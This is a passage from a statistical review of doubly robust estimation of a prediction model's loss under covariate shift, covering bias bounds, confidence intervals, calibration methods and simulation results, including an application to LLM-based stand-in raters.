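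The estimate can also be right when neither fitted function is right everywhere, for example, when the weights are right for some patients and the predicted losses are right for the rest. Burman and colleagues instead choose weights that give certain functions of the covariates, such as age and its square, the same average in the weighted source as in the target. The remaining weight error then averages zero when multiplied by any of those functions. If the error in ĥ is a linear combination of them, the estimate is unbiased even though both fitted functions are wrong.

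### Slowly converging fits

Statisticians use "double robustness" for two properties. Under model double robustness, the estimate approaches the target risk if either fitted function approaches the truth, even if the other never does. Rate double robustness requires both fitted functions to approach the truth but allows them to do so slowly. Uehara, Kato and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, prove the two properties in separate theorems. They estimate how well a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show, would perform in a new population, using records collected under a different rule.

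The second property follows from the product of the two models' errors. Suppose the analyst halves the error in both models in the hospital example, giving weights of 0.75 and 2 and predicted losses of 0.105 and 0.18. The simple estimators' errors then halve, from 0.060 to 0.030, while the doubly robust estimator's error falls by three quarters, from 0.060 to 0.015.

More generally, the bias is never larger than the root-mean-square error of ŵ times that of ĥ, both taken over the source. In the original example these are 1.0 and 0.06, and the bias of 0.060 reaches this limit because the weight and loss errors are exactly proportional across the two groups. With many covariates, the weight and loss errors may be only loosely related, and the bias is then below the limit.

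Chance variation in an average of n cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So does the error of a fitted parametric model, such as a logistic regression, if its form is right. Flexible machine-learning models can fit forms that the analyst did not anticipate, but their errors usually shrink more slowly. Suppose the two fitted models each have an error of n^(−0.3). With 10,000 cases each error is 0.063, about six times 1/√n, and with a million cases each is 0.016, about sixteen times 1/√n. If a simple estimator's bias is as large as one of these errors, it grows relative to chance variation as n increases. The doubly robust estimator's bias depends on the product of the two errors, which is 0.4 times 1/√n with 10,000 cases and 0.25 times 1/√n with a million, so its bias becomes negligible relative to chance variation as n increases.

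The usual condition is that the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), but a better fit of one function can also make up for a worse fit of the other. The bound in Morrison and colleagues' theorem squares both root-mean-square errors, which would allow them to shrink even more slowly. However, the preceding line of their proof has the product without the squares, as the other derivations do.

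This condition is hard to meet with many covariates. The error of Burman and colleagues' weights shrinks at best roughly like n^(−s/(2s+d)), where d is the number of covariates and s measures how smooth the true function is. With s = 2 and two covariates, the exponent is −0.33, and the error shrinks fast enough. With ten covariates the exponent is −0.14, and if the loss model converged at the same rate, the product of the two errors would shrink only like n^(−0.29), which is too slow.

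If one model is misspecified, its error stops shrinking, and the bias falls only as fast as the other model's error. The estimate still approaches the target risk, but perhaps too slowly for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid.

In a randomised experiment, the analyst knows the probability of each action, so one of the two functions is guaranteed to be right. Uehara and colleagues point out that covariate shift removes this guarantee, because the density ratio between the populations is still unknown. Researchers evaluating a prediction model also lack the guarantee, unless they designed the sampling that made the source differ from the target.

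Flexible models create another problem if the analyst applies them to the cases used to fit them. If a loss model memorises every source loss, the differences L_i − ĥ(X_i) are all zero, the correction disappears, and the doubly robust estimate reduces to the conditional-loss estimate. Uehara and colleagues prevent this by cross-fitting. They divide the data into parts, fit the nuisance functions on all parts but one, and apply them to the part left out. They repeat this for each part and average the results. Cross-fitting is necessary even if the prediction model f came from separate data.

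### Right and wrong models in a simulation

Morrison and colleagues tested the estimators with every combination of right and wrong fitted models. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew ten correlated covariates for 1,000 people, about 610 of whom fell in the source. The probability of belonging to the source and the probability of the event both depended on three covariates and their squares. The right fitted models included the squares and the wrong ones omitted them. The prediction model was a logistic regression without the squares. They built it on two thirds of the source cases and used the remaining source cases and the target to evaluate it.

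| Estimator | Fitted models | Average estimate | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted source loss | none | 0.228 | −12% |
| Weighting | right | 0.260 | +0.1% |
| Weighting | wrong | 0.252 | −2.9% |
| Conditional-loss | right | 0.260 | +0.1% |
| Conditional-loss | wrong | 0.235 | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust | both right | 0.260 | 0.0% |
| Doubly robust | weights wrong | 0.260 | +0.1% |
| Doubly robust | losses wrong | 0.259 | −0.2% |
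| Doubly robust | both wrong | 0.243 | −6.4% |

When one of its two models was wrong, the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, even with only about 200 source cases for evaluation. When both were wrong, its bias was between those of the two simple estimators.

The wrong loss model did so badly because it had the same form as the prediction model it was meant to assess. Extreme covariate values, which were more common in the source, made the event more likely. A logistic regression without squared terms cannot represent this pattern, so when fitted to source data it tends to overstate the event's probability among people with moderate values, who were more common in the target. Both models overstated it, so the loss model missed much of the resulting error in the predictions.

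Morrison and colleagues also tried generalised additive models for both nuisance functions. These fit a smooth curve to each covariate, so the analyst does not need to know that the squares matter. With them, the doubly robust estimator had a bias of −1.1%, and its estimates varied 11% more from run to run than with the right logistic regressions. When both logistic regressions were right, the weighting estimates varied 6% more than the doubly robust ones. The conditional-loss estimates varied 5% less, so the doubly robust estimator's protection against a wrong loss model reduced its precision only slightly.

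This test was favourable in some respects. The event was common, the covariate-shift assumption held exactly, and the covariates' effects were additive, so the smooth curves could represent the true pattern.

### The lung cancer application

In the national screening population, the doubly robust estimate of the Brier score differed from the conditional-loss estimate by less than 0.001. A correction this small is expected if the loss model was right, but wrong weights can also produce a correction of zero, as in the last row of the hospital table.

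All the fitted models, including the prediction model under evaluation, were logistic regressions without interactions. If, for example, the effect of long-term smoking depends on another characteristic, the prediction model and the loss model could both miss that interaction, just as both omitted the squared terms in the simulation. The doubly robust estimate would then depend on the weights being correct.

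Those weights had to correct for large differences. According to Morrison and colleagues, 6.3% of trial participants had not finished high school, against 36.2% of the national population, and 4.1% had a history of cancer, against 22.3%. The weights therefore average about 5.7 for people who had not finished high school and 5.4 for people with a history of cancer. If education and past cancer are unrelated in both populations, people with both characteristics need a weight of about 31. They would make up 8% of the target population but about 33 of the nearly 13,000 trial participants available for evaluation. If the two characteristics are related differently in the two populations, a weighting model without interactions gives these people the wrong weight.

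The weighting estimate's standard error was 53% larger than the conditional-loss estimate's and 12% larger than the doubly robust estimate's. Dependence on a few heavily weighted people probably also explains much of the difference.

The researchers also ran a less demanding check, in which they artificially divided the trial into two parts with different covariates. The outcome was a positive first scan, which was more common, occurring in 27.4% of participants. Across 1,000 divisions, the average Brier score from real target outcomes was 0.179. The unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.019 on average, and the three adjusted estimates were off by 0.0014 or less. But the researchers had assigned people to the two parts using a logistic regression without interactions, and they estimated the weights with a model of the same form. The weight model was therefore certain to have the right form,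 which could not be guaranteed in the comparison with the national population.

### Language models as stand-in raters

The doubly robust formula can estimate averages of quantities other than a model's loss. Developers of generative AI systems often ask people to rate outputs for helpfulness or safety, but paid raters may differ from a system's users, and the rated conversations may differ from those that users will have. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average rating that the target population would give. Human ratings take the place of L, and a model that predicts them takes the place of ĥ. The model's inputs are the rater's characteristics, the content of the conversation, and a "persona" rating, which comes from a language model prompted to answer as a person with those characteristics.

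The persona ratings do not have to be accurate. If a simulated rater always scores ten points too high, the prediction model learns from the human ratings to subtract ten. Better persona ratings make human ratings easier to predict, which reduces one factor of the product. But the language model receives only the rater characteristics and content that the analyst already has, so its ratings cannot replace a characteristic missing from the data.

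Guerdan and colleagues describe the estimates as valid if either the rating model or the weighting model is of "sufficient quality". They explain that this phrase refers to the product-of-rates condition, so it does not guarantee valid confidence intervals when the rating model is permanently wrong.

The researchers ran 40 trials in each setting, varying the quality of the persona ratings, the difference between source and target, and the share of raters who dropped out. One dataset contained human ratings of the harmfulness of 300 conversations, from 1 to 4. Another contained 1,000 conversations that a language model, standing in for people, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. For the results below, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings in these datasets. The stated coverage was 95%.

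| Estimator | Harmfulness: average error | Coverage | Helpfulness: average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted source ratings | 0.10 | 0% | 1.30 | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0.34 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Weighting | 0.17 | 7% | 25.49 | 0% |
| Rating model alone | 0.05 | 4% | 0.83 | 2% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 0.05 | 32% | 0.68 | 82% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.02 | 86% | 0.46 | 93% |

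On the helpfulness data, the weighting estimator was off by 25 points, far more than the unadjusted estimate. The doubly robust estimator with weights from separate models was off by less than one point. The product formula suggests this is because the weighting estimator multiplies an error in the weights by the whole rating, which can be as high as 100, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies it only by the difference between the human rating and the predicted one.

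The last two rows use the same formula but fit the weights differently. The first models membership of the target and completion of the rating separately and divides one result by the other, which can produce extreme values. The second fits the weights directly. When no ratings are missing, this means choosing the function b that minimises E_P[b(X)²] − 2E_Q[b(X)]. In the hospital example, this expression is 0.8b₀² + 0.2b₁² − 2(0.4b₀ + 0.6b₁), which is smallest at the true density ratios, b₀ = 0.5 and b₁ = 3.

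*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) reports a similar problem in estimating treatment effects when some outcomes are missing. Conventional methods that divide by a fitted probability were highly sensitive to the analyst's tuning choices.

Guerdan and colleagues also used real language models as personas for the harmfulness data. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, and coverage was better when the correlation was higher. The harmfulness intervals fell short of 95% coverage even with directly fitted weights and the artificial personas.

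### Source outcomes that are missing for some patients

Raters who drop out create the same difficulty as patients whose doctors never order a test. *Double Machine Learning Evaluation Under Distribution Shift and Selection Bias* (2025) and Ulichney and Coston's fuller paper extend the doubly robust estimator to such data. The 2025 work covers cases where the model influences which outcomes doctors observe, for instance because they test the patients it flags. If the model's score depends only on covariates in X, such testing is compatible with the assumption that testing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same covariates.

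Let s(x) be the probability that a source patient with covariates x has a recorded outcome. The estimator now gives each recorded difference L − ĥ a weight of ŵ/ŝ, and its error becomes

E_P[(ŵ(X)s(X)/ŝ(X) − w(X))(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))].

The doubly robust estimate has no bias if the loss model is right. If the loss model is wrong, avoiding bias generally requires two other models to be right, one for the density ratio and one for which outcomes are recorded. Suppose a hospital records outcomes for only half of its chronically ill patients, but the analyst assumes that every outcome is recorded. The effective weight for these patients is then 1.5 instead of 3, even though the fitted density ratio is right. If the loss model predicts a loss of 0.12 for every patient, the estimate falls from 0.180 to 0.144.

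In Ulichney and Coston's simulations with real patients' covariates, the doubly robust estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source hospital's. They fitted the loss model with a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, and used logistic regressions to model hospital membership and whether each outcome was recorded. An estimator that multiplied the two weights and used no loss model had substantial bias. In one of the three hospitals, the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator had the smallest overall error.

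The study then used real laboratory outcomes, including high levels of a hormone that can indicate heart failure. For that outcome, the unadjusted source estimate was well below the doubly robust estimate in two hospitals. Doctors had not tested every patient, so the true error was unknown, and the comparison shows only that the choice of estimator affects the result.

### Adding outcome shift

All of these results assume that the source and target have the same outcome mechanism. If they do not, the target risk is E_Q[h_P(X)] plus the gap E_Q[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)]. The doubly robust estimate misses it by

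E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))] − E_Q[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)].

Double robustness applies only to the first term. The second term contains neither ŵ nor ĥ, so improving the fitted models cannot reduce it.

If chronically ill patients again have an admission rate of 0.6 in the target, the doubly robust estimate has an error of −0.024 when at least one of its two fitted models is right. When both are wrong, with every weight at 1 and every predicted loss at 0.12, the estimate is 0.120. The two wrong models then add −0.060 to the error, for a total of −0.084.

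The two terms can also cancel. The improved models from earlier, with half of each error remaining, give a doubly robust estimate of 0.165. If the admission rate of chronically ill patients in the target is 0.275, the target risk is also 0.165. Completely correcting either model then raises the estimate to 0.180, which is 0.015 too high. An analyst who later compared the two estimates with target outcomes might wrongly conclude that the correction was a mistake.

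In the lung cancer application, errors in the weights and predicted losses could add to or offset any bias from the trial's CT scans. Guerdan and colleagues likewise assume that source and target raters with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content the same way. If paid raters are harsher than users with the same characteristics, the estimated average rating would still be too low even with better personas and weights.

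In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston added outcome shift and gradually increased the difference between the source and target outcome mechanisms. The bias of every estimator grew. The doubly robust estimator and the one that used the product of the two weights performed about equally well, and both did better than the estimators that corrected for only covariate shift or only missing outcomes.

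## Confidence intervals when one fitted model is wrong

Under the covariate-shift assumption, the doubly robust estimate approaches the target risk even if one of its two fitted models is wrong, but its confidence interval can have the wrong width. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's chance error. Analysts estimate the standard error from the data, and the most common method is generally valid only when both models are right.

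### The usual standard error

The common method uses the influence function, which measures how far each person in the data moves the estimate from the true value. In the doubly robust estimate of target risk, a source patient contributes ŵ(X_i)(L_i − ĥ(X_i))/n_P and a target patient contributes (ĥ(X_j) − R̂_DR)/n_Q. Squaring these contributions and adding them up gives the estimated variance,

V̂ = (1/n_P²) Σ ŵ(X_i)²(L_i − ĥ(X_i))² + (1/n_Q²) Σ (ĥ(X_j) − R̂_DR)²,

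and its square root is the standard error. This calculation treats ŵ and ĥ as functions that the analyst knew in advance. If both fitted models approach the truth fast enough, that does no harm in large samples, because their errors affect the estimate only through their product.

Suppose each sample in the hospital example has 1,000 patients. The analyst estimates each group's weight as its share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample, and its conditional loss as its average loss in the source sample. The doubly robust estimate is the average of the two groups' source losses, weighted by their shares of the target sample. The estimate stays the same if the analyst changes only the loss model, so that it predicts 0.12 for everyone, or changes only the weights, so that they all equal 1. The true standard error is therefore 0.0058 in all three cases, but the usual formula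 gives three different values.

| Measure of error | Wrong model | True standard error | Usual formula | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | none | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 95% |
| Brier score | losses all 0.12 | 0.0058 | 0.0076 | 99% |
| Brier score | weights all 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0073 | 99% |
| Classification error | weights all 1 | 0.0217 | 0.0119 | 72% |

In the last row, the model classifies nobody as a future admission, so every admitted patient has a loss of 1 and everyone else a loss of 0. These losses vary most among the chronically ill, who are rare in the source and common in the target. Giving them a weight of 1 instead of 3 makes the interval too narrow, because the formula underweights the uncertainty about their average loss. Under the Brier score, the same wrong weights make the interval too wide, because chronically ill patients' losses (0.36 or 0.16)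 vary less than those of other patients (0.81 or 0.01).

### How fitting errors affect the estimate

Suppose sampling variation changes the fitted weights by a small amount δ(x). By the product formula for the bias, the estimate then moves by about E_P[δ(X)(h_P(X) − ĥ(X))]. If the loss model is right, h_P − ĥ also shrinks as data accumulate, and the movement becomes negligible. If the loss model is permanently wrong, the movement stays proportional to δ, a first-order effect. If the weights come from a logistic regression of the right form, δ is about as large as ordinary sampling variation, so it changes the standard error however large the samples are. Errors in fitting the loss model have the same effect when the weights are permanently wrong.

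In the hospital example with every predicted loss at 0.12, the usual formula understates the uncertainty from the target sample and overstates the uncertainty from the source sample. If the target sample happens to contain 62% chronically ill patients, their fitted weight rises from 3 to 3.1 and the estimate rises by 0.003, which is variation the formula understates. If the source sample happens to contain 22% chronically ill patients instead of 20%, their fitted weight falls to 2.73 and the estimate does not change, but the formula includes such variation as error.

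With 1,000 patients in each sample, the overstatement is larger, so the interval is 31% too wide. With 10,000 source patients and 200 target patients, the understatement is larger, so the interval is 11% too narrow and about 92% of such intervals contain the target risk. The lung cancer evaluation has a similar imbalance, with nearly 13,000 source participants and 189 target respondents.

### Sandwich and bootstrap standard errors

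Two established methods account for the uncertainty from fitting the models. A sandwich variance treats the equations for the models' coefficients and the equation for the estimate as one system, so each person's contribution also includes their effect on the estimate through the coefficients. The bootstrap resamples people with replacement, refits both models to each resample, recalculates the estimate, and uses the standard deviation of these estimates as the standard error.

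Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models*, compared both methods with the usual formula. They estimated the average effect of an exposure on an outcome using two models, one for the outcome and one for the probability of exposure, which supplies the weights. They simulated 5,000 samples of 800 people with three covariates. The wrong models contained only the squared distance of one covariate from its mean, except that the outcome model also included the exposure. The results below are for a standard doubly robust estimator when the exposure has no average effect. The first number in each cell is the average estimated standard error divided by the true one, and the second is the coverage of 95% intervals.

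| Wrong model | Usual formula | Sandwich | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97; 94% | 0.96; 94% | 1.00; 95% |
| Outcome | 2.10; 100% | 0.93; 94% | 1.07; 96% |
| Exposure | 0.89; 92% | 0.98; 95% | 0.99; 95% |
| Both | 0.99; 44% | 0.99; 44% | 0.99; 44% |

When one model was wrong, the sandwich and bootstrap intervals had close to the right coverage. When both were wrong, every method estimated the standard error well, but the intervals were centred on the wrong value. The usual formula did much better in a second set of simulations, where the exposure had an effect of about −60. Its coverage was 97% with a wrong outcome model and 94% with a wrong exposure model, so how accurate the formula is depends heavily on the data.

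Shook-Sa and colleagues explain that the usual interval for an average treatment effect is too wide when the exposure model is right and the outcome model is wrong. The hospital example with 200 target patients shows that the same rule does not hold for target risk, because the interval was too narrow even though the weights were right and the loss model was wrong. Shook-Sa and colleagues caution that their results for the usual formula may not apply to other quantities.

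*Doubly Robust Estimators of Quantile Treatment Effects With Semiparametric Cumulative Probability Models* (2026) reports similar results for a treatment's effect on quantiles, such as the median. Sandwich and bootstrap intervals had close to 95% coverage in every combination of right and wrong models.

*Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference Not Doubly Robust* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure of the usual standard-error formula to a correlation between the equation for the estimate and the equations for a wrong exposure model. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation because it refits the model in every resample. In data on 614 people, some of whom had taken part in a job training programme, the standard error for the programme's effect on earnings was $776 with the usual formula and $816 with the sandwich method.

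However, the derivation assumes that the analyst knows the true outcome model exactly. Errors in the fitted weights would then have no first-order effect on the estimate, so the usual formula would be right even with a wrong exposure model. In practice, the formula fails because the analyst also has to estimate the outcome model, and when the weights are wrong, errors in that fit affect the estimate.

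Wu and colleagues also propose cross-fitting as a repair. In their simulation with a wrong exposure model, the usual formula gave a standard error of 28.7 when the true value was 29.5. With cross-fitting, the formula gave 29.2 and the true value was 29.3. But the general proof that cross-fitting works assumes that fitting errors have no first-order effect on the estimate, and a wrong model creates such an effect. Cross-fitting makes each fit independent of the cases the analyst applies it to, but it doesn't remove the fitting errors.

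Another approach is to fit the models so that the first-order effects disappear. In *Incorporating External Controls for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect on the Treated*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2025) estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it. This requires weighting untreated people to resemble treated ones, much as target risk requires weighting source patients to resemble target patients. For target risk, the analyst would first choose weights that give each covariate the same average in the weighted source as in the target, so that small errors in the coefficients of a linear loss model leave the estimate unchanged. The analyst would then fit that loss model to the source by weighted regression, which removes the first-order effect of errors in the weights.

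With these fits, the usual formula is valid even if one model is wrong. Dai and colleagues use the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, to extend the method to data with more covariates than people, but their theory requires that only a few covariates matter. They developed their extension for treatment effects on continuous outcomes. A squared-error loss is rarely linear in the covariates, so an analyst estimating a Brier score would often need the weights to be right.

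For the doubly robust estimate of target risk, Morrison and colleagues recommend either a sandwich or a bootstrap variance. A bootstrap should resample the source and target separately and refit ŵ and ĥ each time, but keep the prediction model f fixed. In the lung cancer evaluation, the bootstrap would also have to follow the design of NHANES, which samples people in clusters. The models in that evaluation are logistic regressions, so both methods are suitable if at least one model has the right form.

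### Machine-learning fits

When the correct model is a logistic regression, its fitting errors change the standard error, but the estimate remains approximately normal around the target risk. Machine-learning models converge more slowly. If the other model stays wrong however much data there is, the estimate's error can therefore shrink more slowly than the interval's width, so coverage can get worse as the sample grows.

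When one fitted model is wrong, much of the estimate's error may be bias, which a better standard error does not correct. The sandwich method generally does not apply to machine-learning fits. A bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies between resamples, but gives little information about how far the centre of those estimates is from the target risk.

The problem is relevant to common practice. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite a 2023 review of studies that used targeted maximum likelihood, a widely used doubly robust method. Of these studies, 62% fitted their models with SuperLearner, which combines several learning methods. Two thirds did not report how they estimated the variance, and 72% of those that did used the influence-function formula.

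### Targeted updating

In 2014, Mark van der Laan proposed a way to remove this bias, and Benkeser and colleagues developed it further in 2017. When the loss model is accurate but the weights are poor, the bias is the average of (ŵ − w)(h_P − ĥ) over the source. Among patients with the same true loss and the same predicted loss, h_P − ĥ is constant, so only their average weight error matters. If the predicted loss is close to the true one, this average should depend mainly on the predicted loss. The analyst therefore has to estimate a function of only one variable, even if the weights depend on dozens of covariates.

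For target risk, the analyst would estimate the average weight error at each predicted loss, then adjust ĥ until the source residuals, L − ĥ, are uncorrelated with that estimate. The analyst would adjust ŵ in a corresponding way, using the average loss error at each fitted weight. Each adjustment affects the other, so the analyst would repeat them until both conditions hold approximately. The target risk estimate can then be approximately normal around the true value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, even if one fitted function stays wrong however large the sample. This property is called doubly robust asymptotic normality.

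The repeated updating can take a lot of computing time, and each new quantity needs its own derivation. The standard error also requires estimates of the two average-error functions. Existing proofs generally assume that both fits approach their limits reasonably quickly, whether or not those limits are correct, so they do not improve on the usual conditions when both fits are eventually correct but one converges very slowly.

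### Calibrated debiased machine learning

In *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, Lars van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024) replace the repeated updates with a single calibration step, a method they call calibrated debiased machine learning. They developed it for a broad class of averages and tested it on treatment effects, but each step has a counterpart for target risk.

The analyst first uses cross-fitting, so that each patient's predicted loss and weight come from models fitted without that patient's data. The analyst then calibrates the predicted losses by isotonic regression, which replaces them with the non-decreasing step function that best fits the observed source losses. The calibrated prediction on each step is the average loss of the source patients there, so the residuals average zero at every calibrated prediction and are uncorrelated with any function of it. The average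 weight error at each calibrated prediction is such a function, so the analyst does not need to estimate it.

The weights need calibration too. The analyst chooses the non-decreasing function g that minimises

(1/n_P) Σ g(ŵ(X_i))² − (2/n_Q) Σ g(ŵ(X_j)),

where the first sum runs over source patients and the second over target patients. On each step of g, the calibrated weight is the step's share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample. The analyst then puts the calibrated weights and losses into the ordinary doubly robust formula.

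In the hospital example, the earlier half-corrected models gave an estimate of 0.165, using weights of 0.75 and 2 and predicted losses of 0.105 and 0.18. Both models rank the two groups correctly, so in large samples calibration changes the weights to 0.5 and 3 and the losses to 0.09 and 0.24, which raises the estimate to 0.180. In general, calibration can correct a fitted function that differs from the true one only by an increasing transformation. It cannot add information that the function lacks, so it cannot separate the groups if a model gives everyone the same value.

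For the confidence interval, the analyst draws bootstrap resamples but keeps the original machine-learning fits. For each resample, the analyst recalculates only the two isotonic regressions and the final formula, which is quick. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error.

### Conditions for a valid interval

The rate condition requires the root-mean-square error of one calibrated function to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The other may converge arbitrarily slowly or converge to a wrong function, and the analyst does not need to know which one is accurate. This condition replaces the usual one on the product of the two errors.

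Suppose there are ten covariates and the density ratio has smoothness 2, the value used earlier for Burman and colleagues' weights. At the typical rates that van der Laan and colleagues use, the ordinary doubly robust estimator requires a loss function with smoothness above 12.5. With calibration, smoothness above 5 is enough, though that is still a strong requirement.

The method also needs a condition called partial orthogonality. If the loss model is the accurate one, the true loss must add almost no information about the weight error beyond what the predicted loss provides. More precisely, calibration leaves a term that depends on this extra information and on the remaining error in ĥ, and that term must shrink at least as fast as the square of ĥ's error. This holds if the average weight error varies smoothly with the true and predicted losses. If the weights are the accurate fit, the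 same condition applies with the roles of the loss and the weights exchanged.

The condition can fail if the two models' errors follow the same pattern. Suppose the loss model still slightly underestimates losses for one kind of patient, and the weights are badly wrong for the same patients. If other patients have the same predicted loss, calibration averages over both kinds and may leave the bias in place. An analyst cannot rule this out from the fitted functions alone, because the condition involves the true ones. Earlier work has shown that no method can improve on the product condition without an extra assumption. When partial orthogonality fails, the worst-case bias after calibration is generally smaller than the usual limit and never larger.

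If one fitted function stays wrong, the normal approximation holds for each fixed population, but a very similar population may need a much larger sample before the approximation becomes accurate. The possible loss of coverage grows with the error in the wrong function, so it is still worth fitting both models as well as possible.

### Benchmark results

Van der Laan and colleagues first simulated 5,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 250 to 10,000. They deliberately used a wrong logistic regression for either the treatment or the outcome and a flexible method for the other. Calibration gave less bias and better coverage than both the ordinary doubly robust estimator and targeted updating. The bootstrap performed much like a formula that includes the extra terms. The usual formula, which omits those terms, gave intervals that were too narrow or too wide depending on which model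 was wrong. All the fits used cross-fitting, so this is evidence that cross-fitting does not generally fix the usual formula.

In another simulation, both fitted models were flexible, but the probability of treatment was a complicated function of up to 16 covariates. The ordinary and calibrated estimators performed similarly with few covariates. As the number of covariates grew, the ordinary estimator's coverage fell sharply, while the calibrated estimator's stayed closer to 95%.

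The next experiment used benchmark datasets that combine real covariates with simulated outcomes, so the true treatment effect is known. Both estimators used boosted decision trees. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals and the root-mean-square error of the estimates relative to the average size of the effect.

| Dataset | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, calibrated | Error, ordinary | Error, calibrated |
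|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 causal inference challenge, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 1.01 | 0.607 |
| 2017 challenge, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| 2017 challenge, setting 22 | 40% | 80% | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| 2017 challenge, setting 24 | 30% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.269 |
| 2018 challenge, 10,000 people | 63% | 73% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Infant health programme | 58% | 55% | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| Job training, CPS controls | 14% | 65% | 0.193 | 0.33 |
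| Job training, PSID controls | 48% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.432 |
| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.112 | 0.11 |

Calibration improved coverage in seven of the nine rows, often by a large amount, but coverage reached 95% only on the twins data, where the ordinary estimator did equally well. In the two job training datasets, named after the surveys that supplied their control groups, calibration reduced the bias but increased the overall error by 71% and 127%, so the estimates must have varied much more. Both datasets have few treated people (167 of 16,177 and 175 of 2,675). Van der Laan and colleagues also limited extreme treatment probabilities for the ordinary estimator but relied on calibration to do so for their own, which may explain part of the difference.

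### From treatment effects to target risk

The mathematics of calibration carries over fairly directly from treatment studies to target risk. In a treatment study, the analyst averages a fitted outcome over everyone, even though the outcome under treatment is observed only in treated people. Estimating target risk similarly involves averaging a fitted loss over the target when losses are observed only for source patients. The conditions in van der Laan and colleagues' main theorem explicitly allow averaging over a different population from the one that supplied the outcomes.

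Their bootstrap is less general. They describe it for averages over a single population and note that a similar procedure is possible for other quantities if the analyst also resamples the data that define the average. For target risk, the analyst would resample source and target patients separately and refit both isotonic regressions. Neither their experiments nor those of Shook-Sa and colleagues include the loss of a prediction model in a separate target sample, so the coverage figures may not apply to target risk.

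A small target sample, such as the 189 respondents in the lung cancer evaluation, is a particular concern because many of the calibrated weights would depend on a handful of people. Diagnoses are also rare, and each one has a squared-error loss close to 1 when the predicted probability is low. A few diagnoses among heavily weighted trial participants could therefore change the estimate and its standard error considerably, and a normal approximation might be poor even with nearly 13,000 source participants.

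## When both fitted models are wrong or the populations barely overlap

Calibration and sandwich standard errors rely on at least one of the two fitted models being accurate, but in practice both models are usually approximations. How much this matters depends on the data. In Morrison and colleagues' simulation, the doubly robust estimator with two wrong models had a bias between those of the two simple estimators. The result was far worse in an older simulation, which statisticians still use to test new estimators.

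### Two wrong models in a simulation

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a population with about half the outcomes missing and estimated the average outcome for everyone. In covariate-shift terms, the people with recorded outcomes are the source, the whole population is the target, and the outcome is the loss. Each person's weight is one divided by their probability of having a recorded outcome.

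Four hidden variables, z₁ to z₄, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is

y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7z₂ + 13.7z₃ + 13.7z₄ + a small random error,

and the log-odds of having a recorded outcome are −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄. The true mean is 210, but it is 200 among people with recorded outcomes and 220 among the rest. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the hidden variables:

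x₁ = exp(z₁/2), x₂ = z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10, x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³, x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)².

An analyst would naturally fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability that the outcome is recorded. Both models have the wrong form in x₁ to x₄, but in a sample of 200 people, the linear regression explained 81% of the variance in recorded outcomes, and the usual diagnostic plots showed little sign of a problem. Each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values.

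Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. When both models were wrong, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for outcome regression (the counterpart of the conditional-loss estimator), 12.1 for weighting and 157 for the doubly robust estimator. None of the several other doubly robust estimators they tried did better than outcome regression, and they concluded that using two wrong models is not necessarily better than using one.

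*Rescuing double robustness* (Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder, 2026) repeats the simulation and also examines confidence intervals. The table gives root-mean-square errors for samples of 1,000, and the coverage of the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals.

| Wrong model | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust | Doubly robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 95.1% |
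| Weights | 1.1 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 95.5% |
| Outcome regression | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 97.0% |
| Both | 1.7 | 11.1 | 77.6 | 72.2% |

The doubly robust estimator performed about as well as the better simple estimator when one model was wrong, but when both were wrong, it got worse as the sample grew. At 200 people, its error was 21.9 and its coverage was 92%.

The two studies used the same design, but their errors for the doubly robust estimator were 157 and 78. These errors are averages dominated by a few extreme samples, so they vary widely between sets of 1,000 samples. The median absolute error was 5.3 in both studies, twice that of weighting and more than four times that of outcome regression, so the doubly robust estimator also does worse in typical samples.

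### How the errors compound

The doubly robust estimator can be wrong even when both simple estimators are right. Suppose that in the hospital example every fitted weight is 1.5 and every predicted loss is 0.18. The weighting estimate is 1.5 × 0.120 = 0.180 and the conditional-loss estimate is also 0.180, so both equal the target risk by luck. The doubly robust estimate is

0.18 + 1.5 × (0.120 − 0.18) = 0.090,

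which is half the target risk.

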